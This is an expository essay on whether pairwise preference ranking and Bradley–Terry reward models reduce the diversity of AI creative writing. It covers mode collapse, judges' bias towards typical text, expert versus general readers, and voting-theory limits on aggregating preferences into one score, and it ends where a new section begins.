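# Does pairwise preference ranking distort training for open-ended creative tasks?

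## How comparisons become training, and what would count as distortion

In pairwise preference ranking, a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a formula turns many such picks into scores. Developers of language and image models use the method both to train a model towards the winning answers and to rank finished models against each other. Much of its appeal is that it needs no answer key. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert examples of good answers.

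Many of the requests people send to these models are open-ended tasks, such as "write a story", which have many good answers and no single best one. A vote between two stories records which one the reader preferred, but not whether the reader would have been glad to have both. If training follows the votes closely enough, the model may write the preferred kind of story every time. Researchers disagree about how much this happens and how much of it the pairwise comparison itself causes.

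### From one vote to a changed model

Suppose someone asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's customers sent similar requests to its early models. A base model, which has only been pretrained on text, may respond with a story, or with four more story requests, since the web also contains lists of writing prompts. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant.

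The process usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples, and their SFT data covered roughly 13,000 prompts. The model then writes several versions of the bear story, and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor four to nine answers at once and split each ranking into all its pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave thirty-six. Two contractors agreed on the winner about 73% of the time, across all kinds of task.

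The usual tool for turning votes into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output one score, r, and derives from two scores the chance that one output beats the other:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins equals exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 readers in 100 prefer story A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90–10 split gives about 2.2. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the odds unchanged, because they depend only on the gap.

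The formula has no term for the other stories the model writes, so a plot earns the same score the first time it appears and the thousandth. A gap of 0.41 could mean that every reader was nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards A, or that 60 readers loved A and 40 couldn't stand it.

Developers can't collect votes on every story a model might write, so they train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the gaps between its scores fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. The scores are an imperfect substitute for real votes. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of contractors whose votes they were trained on, and about 70% of the choices of other contractors.

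Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the starting point, and maximise

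average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. It is the average, over answers from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

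This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer, r(x,y) is its reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Say the reference model wrote bear stories A and B equally often. With β = 1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies A's odds by 1.5, and the trained model writes the two in the ratio 60 to 40, just as the readers voted. Any smaller β makes the ratio more lopsided than the vote.

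The reference model's habits also carry through. A plot that the SFT model hardly ever wrote starts from a tiny probability, and only a very large reward can make it common. (All this describes the ideal solution. Actual training only approximates it.)

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. They rearranged the equation so that the reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The developer can therefore train directly on pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still assumes one score per answer and still includes β.

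Preference comparisons now often involve no human judge. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes a shift towards AI judges, which tend to favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a recent open model, describes DPO pairs that match a model's answer with a deliberately worse one. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of that sort and another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, neither of which requires a human reader's judgement of fiction.

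Developers also apply pairwise rewards directly to fiction. The method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses no human preference data in training, yet people preferred the trained model's creative writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

Evaluation uses the same arithmetic. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), creative professionals chose between two outputs at a time, with six pairs per prompt, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a rating for each AI model. Arena, a public site, also ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous models' answers.

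### What users noticed in 2022

Complaints about narrow outputs predate most research on them. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, collected odd behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked whether bugs are real, the model replied nearly the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer, and often put more than 99% probability on the next word. When asked for a random number up to 100, it heavily favoured 97, while an earlier base model spread its choices fairly evenly. When given the opening of a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, it repeatedly made the narrator walk out.

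The post's original title wrongly blamed RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and the comments beneath it explain that OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. A rating out of seven is not a pairwise comparison, so the best-known early case of narrowing came from a model whose last training step used no pairwise votes. However, the top-rated outputs came from earlier models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

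Conjecture's researchers later tried the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, they report that the fixation on 97 was gone and that a base model also had the narrator leave in the lawyer story. One commenter was unconvinced, having found the RLHF model far harder to steer in poetry than its predecessor, and suggested that the test measured the wrong thing. A model can have many options for its next word and still write poems that all turn out alike. Both observations could well be right, but neither side had a controlled comparison because OpenAI had not published the training data.

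### What would count as distortion

"Distortion" could cover almost any change a critic dislikes, so it helps to fix on changes that someone can test for.

One possible distortion is a loss of variety within a single model, which researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse when it is large. A simple test is to request the bear story from the same model sixteen times and see how many different stories come back. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, ran this sort of test on Olmo 3 with story prompts. They measured variety as an effective number of outputs, which is the number of equally common, fully distinct outputs that would be as varied as the sample. For sixteen stories, it fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 after full post-training. With an AI as judge, the post-trained models also had a win rate above 97% against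 the base model. So the individual stories got better while the set became less varied, and the win rate did not reflect the loss of variety.

Homogeneity between models is separate from repetition within one model. A writer who finds one assistant repetitive can switch to another, but that helps only if the other writes something different. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each open-ended request. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. If the models were perfectly distinct, all 50 would have come from a single model.

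In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the baseline behind that number. The original work judged similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, and any two stories about a bear and a seal will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity with a stricter baseline, but they attributed much of the measured effect to the shared prompt.

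The remaining candidate is drift towards eye-catching style. It is the hardest to define, because a style that readers like becomes a fault only when it wins quick side-by-side votes and then spreads to outputs where nobody wanted it. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* has an early example. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 wrote summaries about 65% longer than its predecessor's, and when the testers asked for one sentence, it averaged 42 words against 23. It was also much better at rhyming on request, which is an improvement, but rhyming when the user has asked for free verse is a distortion. Gwern's overview *Generative AI mode collapse* lists that among the symptoms. Gwern argues that such habits last because each output looks "shiny" by itself, and the sameness shows only across a large collection.

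Training can reduce variety harmlessly by removing bad outputs. If a base model writes sixteen bear stories and six of them break off or leave out the bear, a model that no longer writes those six is less varied, but readers lose nothing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from genuine narrowing on tasks with checkable answers, by measuring variety first among all outputs and then among only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in variety remained among correct answers, so that share was genuine narrowing. The share was 57–64% on mathematics and under 10% on one set of programming problems. These figures don't transfer to fiction, where no test marks a story correct and somebody has to decide which stories are good enough before counting how many kinds there are.

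A second choice is how much variety to want. The base model's variety is a convenient reference point, but it isn't necessarily the right amount. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) instead measures a model against a target set of outputs, which the model can miss by being too varied or too uniform. For creative work, a range of competent human answers to the same prompt seems the more sensible target, though it costs more to collect.

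### Where a distortion could come from

Training a model on pairwise votes could introduce distortion through any of four sources: the pairwise format, the judges' tastes, the reduction of votes to one score, and the optimisation. Each needs a different fix, so misidentifying the source wastes money.

Pairwise ranking may distort training because the judge sees only two stories, never the whole set. A judge who has to pick a winner can't record that both stories are worth keeping, or that one repeats a character, such as a seal called Sammy, from dozens of others. If that is the problem, it could be fixed by allowing ties, or by showing judges several outputs together and asking about their range. *UniCreative* (2026), however, argues that comparison fits human intuition about creative writing better than separate scores do, and that it curbs the reward for length.

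Judges' tastes affect their judgments in any format. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research arguing that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. If they do, they'll presumably also give familiar stories higher marks out of ten, so dropping pairwise votes wouldn't remove the bias. The developer would need other judges, different instructions, or a correction for the bias.

Reducing votes to one score discards who disagreed and why. If 60 readers love story A and 40 hate it, their votes become a score gap of 0.41. Better judges wouldn't fix this, because the disagreement may be reasonable. Preserving it requires fitting several scores, or one for each group of readers. The single score may also have little to do with taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested the standard type of reward model on pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. The model picked the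 preferred text only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Optimisation can narrow the output even when the score is right. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes how the ideal RLHF solution can use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when a reader has no strong preference between them. Rafailov and colleagues present the KL penalty as a guard against this narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The two accounts are compatible, and on either one β, the weight on the penalty, matters a great deal. A developer can address the problem by raising β or changing what the training maximises, but not by recruiting more thoughtful readers.

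## What judges favour when they compare two pieces of writing

A developer who wants votes on bear stories must decide who will judge them and whether the judges will compare stories in pairs or mark each one separately. Either decision can bias the results before any model trains on them. Researchers most often discuss a bias towards familiar writing. The best-known measurement of it comes from answers that were marked separately rather than compared in pairs, and few of them were fiction.

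### Measuring a taste for the familiar

Typicality bias is judges' tendency to favour familiar, predictable text over equally good but less usual text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a basic cause of diversity collapse. They drew on psychological findings that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, think better of text that is easy to process, and question information less when it fits their expectations. Annotators with these habits would prefer the conventional bear story even when the odd one was just as good.

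To test the idea, the researchers needed a number for how typical a text is, and they took it from a base model. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in light of the tokens before it. The average logarithm of those probabilities is higher for more predictable text. *Verbalized Sampling* then splits the reward into parts:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

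Here r_true is the real merit of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the base model, and ε is a noise term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The weight α measures the bias towards typical answers. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers tends to win.

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. The standard error was about 0.07 in both cases, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

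Being one standard deviation more typical than its rival multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 under one base model and 1.47 under the other. An answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical. The researchers also analysed all 28,283 pairs, adjusting statistically for correctness instead of matching on it, and got slightly lower values of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

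They ran a looser check on four preference datasets with five base models. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. I put less weight on this result because the check didn't control for the quality of the answers.

 One of the four datasets also takes its labels from GPT-4, so it says little about human taste.

### How the bias could narrow a model

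The ideal result of RLHF multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Putting the biased reward into that formula gives

exp(r/β) = exp(r_true/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref) × exp(ε/β)

The middle factor is simply π_ref raised to the power α/β. The last factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Multiplying by the π_ref that was already in the formula leaves

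π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

When several answers have equal merit, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so only the power term distinguishes them. Any power above one shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose a reference model has three plots for the bear story, which readers think equally good. The bear befriends a seal in 50% of the stories, gets lost in 30% and opens an ice-cream stall in 20%. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.5, the power is 1 + 0.57/0.5, or 2.14. Raising 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to that power gives 0.227, 0.076 and 0.032, and dividing each by their sum gives new shares of 67.8%, 22.7% and 9.5%. The seal plot's share rises by about 18 percentage points, although readers don't think it better than the others. A smaller β would raise the power and increase that share further.

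These numbers are only illustrative. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token. For a 300-token story, the total is 300 times the average, so α must be divided by 300 in the exponent. The exponent is then about 1.004, which would barely change the three shares.

The bias measured in HelpSteer still matters, but it is evidence of only a moderate push towards typical stories. A story one standard deviation more typical than an equally good rival has odds of 1.42 to 1 of winning a vote, and training with β = 0.5 squares that advantage to about 2 to 1. The much stronger sharpening in the example requires judges to respond to how probable a whole story or plot is, which the fit did not measure.

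### What the HelpSteer scores can't separate

To build the *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA used one of its own models, with 43 billion parameters, to write four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 annotators in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Many prompts asked for a summary, a rewrite or facts from a supplied text. Open-ended generation and brainstorming each made up roughly a tenth of the prompts.

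Correctness in this dataset means including all the pertinent facts without errors. It is reasonable to match two summaries this way, but the criterion hardly constrains fiction. Two bear stories can both earn full marks even if one is wonderful and the other is dull.

Coherence is a more awkward problem, because the typicality analysis adjusted only for correctness. Coherence had its own score, which correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. Elsewhere in their paper, Wang and colleagues use predictability under a base model as an automatic measure of coherence, scoring more predictable text as more coherent. That same predictability counts as bias in the typicality analysis. Some of α is probably credit that annotators rightly gave to clear prose.

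Unusual text from a language model often deserves to lose a comparison. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that quality falls when text is either very likely or very unlikely, and that making a model's word choices more random adds more incoherence than novelty. A better test for fiction would measure whether readers still favour the more predictable of two stories that experts have graded as equally good.

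Annotators scored each HelpSteer answer independently, and Zhang and colleagues later built pairs from those scores. Whatever α measures, it appeared without anyone choosing between two texts, which supports the suspicion that dropping pairwise votes wouldn't remove the bias.

### Professional writers and general readers

The choice of judge can reverse a result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had two groups judge the same pairs of excerpts. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Each writer received twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

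The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. On writing quality, the MFA writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. These percentages follow from the published odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio divides the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's, which gives the square of the AI excerpt's odds, so the ratios look more extreme than the percentages.

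*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports results from the same writing task with 131 general readers and a majority vote on each pair. Panels of three experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, compared with 44.0% for panels of five general readers. Majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is among individual judges. If each of three experts independently chose the human excerpt 73.5% of the time, their majority would choose it 82.7% of the time.

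Both groups had to explain their choices. General readers praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One of them complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace is known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and whether an image served the theme. They also marked excerpts down for explaining too much.

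The experts' preference for human writing reversed when Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Experts then chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the earlier AI excerpts but only 3% of the new ones. Before the fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between an excerpt's detectability and the experts' dislike of it. Afterwards it accounted for almost none. It seems that the experts had objected partly to the habits of default AI prose, and that general readers either didn't notice them or didn't mind them.

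A developer who trained a model on general readers' votes would have rewarded the prompted models' prose as it stood, while MFA writers' votes would have penalised it. General readers' liking for easy prose also fits the psychology behind typicality bias, although neither paper measured how predictable the excerpts were. Experts can share this liking. After learning the results, one writer admitted to having looked mainly for readability and perhaps having chosen the easier piece over the more unusual one.

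The task was narrow. Judges compared short imitations with the content already fixed, so they couldn't reward an original plot. The models date from 2024, and the experts had written the human pieces themselves.

A similar split appears when judges score stories. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) pooled five datasets containing 1,471 texts and scores from 101 annotators. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and shifts in emotion, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from them. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and richness of language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

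One of the five datasets comes from *Art or Artifice?* (2023), an earlier project led by Chakrabarty. Its experts judged 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by AI models, against 14 yes-or-no criteria, and the human stories met far more of them. All five datasets used scores or yes-or-no answers, so the pairwise format can't have caused the split. But each dataset drew on one kind of reader, so some of the difference Marco and colleagues found between readers may come from differences between the stories they read. The MFA experiment avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

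### When the judge is a model

An AI judge could have a typicality bias of its own, favouring text it can easily predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training strengthens this bias, using saved versions of two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from before and after SFT and DPO. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, seeing every pair in both orders.

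Training made the models write more predictable stories but hardly changed how they judged stories. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7–9% less surprising per token than their base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24–25% less surprising. When the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, however, an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair can't be ruled out.

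This result fits poorly with a simple version of the typicality account, in which preference training teaches a model to favour predictable text and the model then writes it. In these two families, the models' writing changed far more than their judgments of which text was better. But those judgments may not reveal everything the models learned from DPO, so weaker versions of the account could still be true.

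Before using any judge, the researchers checked that it could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more *creative*, every trained model failed and only the two base models passed. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time.

AI judges seem to favour text from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from others. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the apparent preference by 61%. This is a correlation, and the paper does not establish whether familiarity causes the preference. The finding is compatible with the story experiment, where no judge saw its own family's work. A simple precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the model being trained.

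### Pairs or ratings

Several recent projects on creative writing prefer pairwise comparison to absolute scores. *UniCreative* argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, so its meaning can vary between judges and prompts. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, say that comparison captures subtle differences better and is easier for the evaluator. Both arguments are plausible, but both projects trained models with AI judges and neither tested the claim on people. Cao and colleagues also warn that rewarding only pairwise wins may lead a model to rely on a few winning patterns, and they add a separate reward for variety.

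The evidence from human judges in favour of pairwise comparison comes mostly from images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings by rating them individually and by comparing them in pairs, and they agreed with each other more when comparing pairs. Agreement improved most for overall quality and for *yijing*, roughly the mood or conception of a painting, and least for colour. Comparison therefore helped most with the vaguest criteria, which is encouraging for fiction, where most criteria are vague.

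*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Eight people judged image captions, and direct comparisons produced more agreement than ratings did and took less time. To measure agreement the same way for both, the researchers converted each person's ratings into implied comparisons.

Ratings of creative writing can be unreliable. In *CLIN* (2026), five annotators scored short Persian literary texts. The reliability of their average scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.49 for creativity and 0.40 for originality. The standard formula for estimating a single annotator's reliability gives about 0.16 for creativity.

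Experienced raters can do much better. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), raters who had used the same scale before agreed on story scores with a weighted kappa of 0.48, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. They received all the stories at once and could change earlier marks, so they were probably comparing stories as they rated them. This may be a good compromise, because it gives each score a reference point and still lets a rater give two different stories the same high mark.

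Untrained readers can disagree widely even when they compare pieces in pairs. In the MFA experiment, experts comparing prompted AI and human excerpts on quality reached a kappa of 0.41, while general readers reached 0.08 on the same pairs. Low agreement may reflect real variety in taste rather than bad judging, but the gap suggests that the choice of judges can matter more than the choice of format.

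Agreement is also a limited goal, because if every judge prefers familiar prose, a more reliable format will record that preference more reliably. Pairs can take more work to collect, and Wang and colleagues chose ratings partly because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers.

For creative work, the evidence supports collecting both comparisons, to rank the stories, and ratings, to show whether the losing story was worth keeping. None of these studies had the same judges compare and rate the same fiction, so we still don't know how much the format alone affects their preferences.

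### Signs of a biased vote set

Position bias is the easiest to check for. If the developer randomises which answer appears first, the first answer should win about half the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of 40,476 comparisons, reports an average preference of −0.003 with a standard deviation of 1.95, which is almost exactly balanced. With an AI judge, the developer can show each pair twice, in opposite orders. Cao and colleagues treat a pair as a tie if the verdict flips, and leave it out of training.

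Judges may give too much weight to the opening lines. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this prefix bias and lists it among the common faults of preference data, along with flattery, wordiness and formatting habits. One test is to train a small model to predict the judges' votes from first sentences alone. If it does nearly as well as a model given whole stories, the judges may not have read much beyond the opening.

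Public votes bring problems that hired judges don't. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, warns that users may mark an answer down because it arrived slowly, regardless of its content. Recording response times, or holding back the faster answer until both are ready, would address this problem.

Annotators' written reasons also give some evidence of what they favour. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned anything sycophantic. But this is weak evidence that style had no effect, because the annotators had been told to focus on substance and people don't always know why they liked something.

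A developer can look for typicality bias by repeating the HelpSteer analysis on the new votes, using a base model's per-token probabilities. The analysis should adjust for coherence and length, or it will count a preference for good prose as bias. *Who Judges Matters* recommends a similar check for AI judges, using the judge's own probabilities.

The most informative check is probably to have experts judge a sample of the pairs and see where they disagree with the original judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their MFA writers $75 for every ten comparisons of quality. At that rate, three experts could each judge 200 pairs for $4,500 in total.

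## Turning disagreeing votes into one score

Even well-chosen judges will disagree about bear stories, because people want different things from fiction. The Bradley–Terry model and standard reward models still give each story a single score.

### Three stories and three kinds of reader

Suppose a model has written an experimental version of the bear story, a familiar version and a sentimental one, and readers rank them like this:

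| Share of readers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Experimental | Familiar | Sentimental |
| 40% | Sentimental | Familiar | Experimental |
| 20% | Familiar | No preference between the other two | |

The familiar story beats the experimental one 60–40, with votes from its own fans and fans of the sentimental story. It beats the sentimental story by the same margin. The experimental and sentimental stories tie if the indifferent readers split evenly. The Bradley–Terry scores are then ln 1.5, or 0.41, for the familiar story and 0 for the other two.

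These scores reproduce all three results perfectly, so the developer can't tell from the fit that something is missing. Yet only 20% of readers like the top-scoring story best, so giving everyone only that story would deny the other 80% their favourite. If the same scores came from nearly indifferent readers, they would lose little by getting only that story.

The votes contained some of the missing information. If each reader compares all three pairs, the records show that the people who chose the experimental story over the familiar one also chose the familiar one over the sentimental one. The Bradley–Terry fit discards that pattern because it uses only the total wins for each pair.

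The votes don't record how strongly readers prefer one story to another. Suppose readers would give their favourite story 10 out of 10 and their last choice 0, and fans of the familiar story would give each of the others 5. If everyone else gives the familiar story 6, it averages 6.8, against 5 for each rival. If they give it 3, the votes stay the same, but it averages 4.4 and becomes the worst of the three.

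A magazine with room for one version could still reasonably print the familiar story, since it beats either rival in a straight vote and is nobody's last choice. Printing the experimental story would delight 40% of readers but give another 40% the version they like least. Voting theorists call an option that wins every head-to-head contest a Condorcet winner, and many think a good voting rule should always choose it.

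Unlike the magazine, a writing assistant usually answers readers one at a time, and they can ask again. If it offered all three versions, every reader would find their favourite. The familiar story, though defensible for a single slot, is therefore a poor choice for ten thousand separate requests. How often a trained model writes it also depends on how strongly the training acts on that gap of 0.41.

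### Preference learning as a Borda count

The Condorcet winner doesn't always get the top score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies votes that depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model can't observe, such as who is voting. It proves that, with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank outputs in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other outputs, which in the example above is 60% for the familiar story and 45% for each of the others.

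Now suppose readers rank a different set of three stories. 60% rank them comic, gentle, dull, and the other 40% rank them gentle, dull, comic. The comic story is most readers' favourite and beats each rival 60–40, so it averages 60%. The gentle story gets 40% of the votes against the comic one and 100% against the dull one, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score.

A gentle story may be a fair compromise here too, but a developer should worry that it wins because of the dull story, which nobody ranks first. If the developer drops the dull story, the comic story wins. The choice of outputs to compare can therefore change which of two stories the training rewards, even when no reader changes their mind.

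*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models can feel like "the safe average", a common complaint, partly because of the formula's pull towards consensus and not only because of deliberate safety training. By contrast, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. However, with only one vote per pair, the data can't show a 60–40 split.

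The Borda count also limits how much a strong feeling can matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is equivalent to averaging an output's percentile in each reader's own ranking. A reader who loves a story can do no more than rank it first, so loving it counts the same as narrowly preferring it to every other story.

The researchers give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives a minority of advice it badly needs. The researchers also point out that giving the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

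The problem disappears if readers' departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same pattern for every output. The scores then rank outputs by their average value to readers. In fiction, every story would have to divide readers equally, which seems unlikely when some take risks and others don't. Otherwise, more votes may not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. The familiar story's two possible averages, 6.8 and 4.4, show why.

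### How much satisfaction a single score can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can get. They define "distortion" as the best average satisfaction that any choice of outputs could give users, divided by the average satisfaction that a training method achieves, in the worst case. It does not measure how varied the outputs are. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the satisfaction they could have had.

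In their model, each reader assigns every output a value u between 0 and 1 and then votes with some randomness:

P(a reader prefers x to y) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(u(x) − u(y)))]

The number k sets how closely votes follow values. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With k = 5, a reader who values one story at 1 and another at 0 picks the first story 99.3% of the time. A reader who values them at 0.1 and 0 picks the first story 62.2% of the time. Votes therefore carry some information about strength of feeling, but they understate large differences. The first reader's difference in value is ten times the second's, yet it moves the vote only about four times as far from an even split.

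That flattening can hide a story that a minority loves. Suppose 20% of readers value a strange story at 1 and every ordinary story at 0, while the other 80% value each ordinary story at 0.1 and the strange one at 0. The strange story then wins 50.1% of its votes against any ordinary story. If the group sizes changed slightly, every contest would be an exact tie, and no method could identify the strange story from the votes if each reader voted only once. Yet the strange story's average value is 0.20, about 2.5 times the 0.08 average for an ordinary story.

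Gölz and colleagues turned this construction into a general limit. When each reader votes once and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.53 for k = 5. For the usual Bradley–Terry scores, with nothing to keep the model near its starting point, they proved that distortion is at most the square of that number, or 6.4. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the ceiling to twice the limit, or 5.07. So in this setting, a single score at worst doubles a loss that developers couldn't have ruled out anyway.

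The result is much worse when training has to stay close to a reference model, where the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k. The proof uses three stories, one of which the reference model almost never writes. Readers mostly compare the other two with that one, so the scores fit those votes but are wrong about how the two compare with each other. Those two are the only stories training can realistically choose between. It is not known whether the distortion can be as large when readers compare outputs the model tends to write. Until it is, collecting votes on the model's typical outputs is a sensible precaution.

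Gölz and colleagues also note that Arena fits its leaderboard the same way. Its top-ranked model could therefore be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores. It looks for a mix of outputs that wins at least half of its votes against any other mix within the permitted distance of the reference model. Even with this restriction, the method achieves the lowest possible distortion, so it does as well on average satisfaction as theory allows. Without the restriction, it would still answer the three-story example with the familiar story every time, because that story beats both of the others.

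These are worst cases, and results for real readers may be much better. Results can also be good on average but bad for a minority, so *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for groups of users instead of the whole population.

### Twenty-five readers per answer

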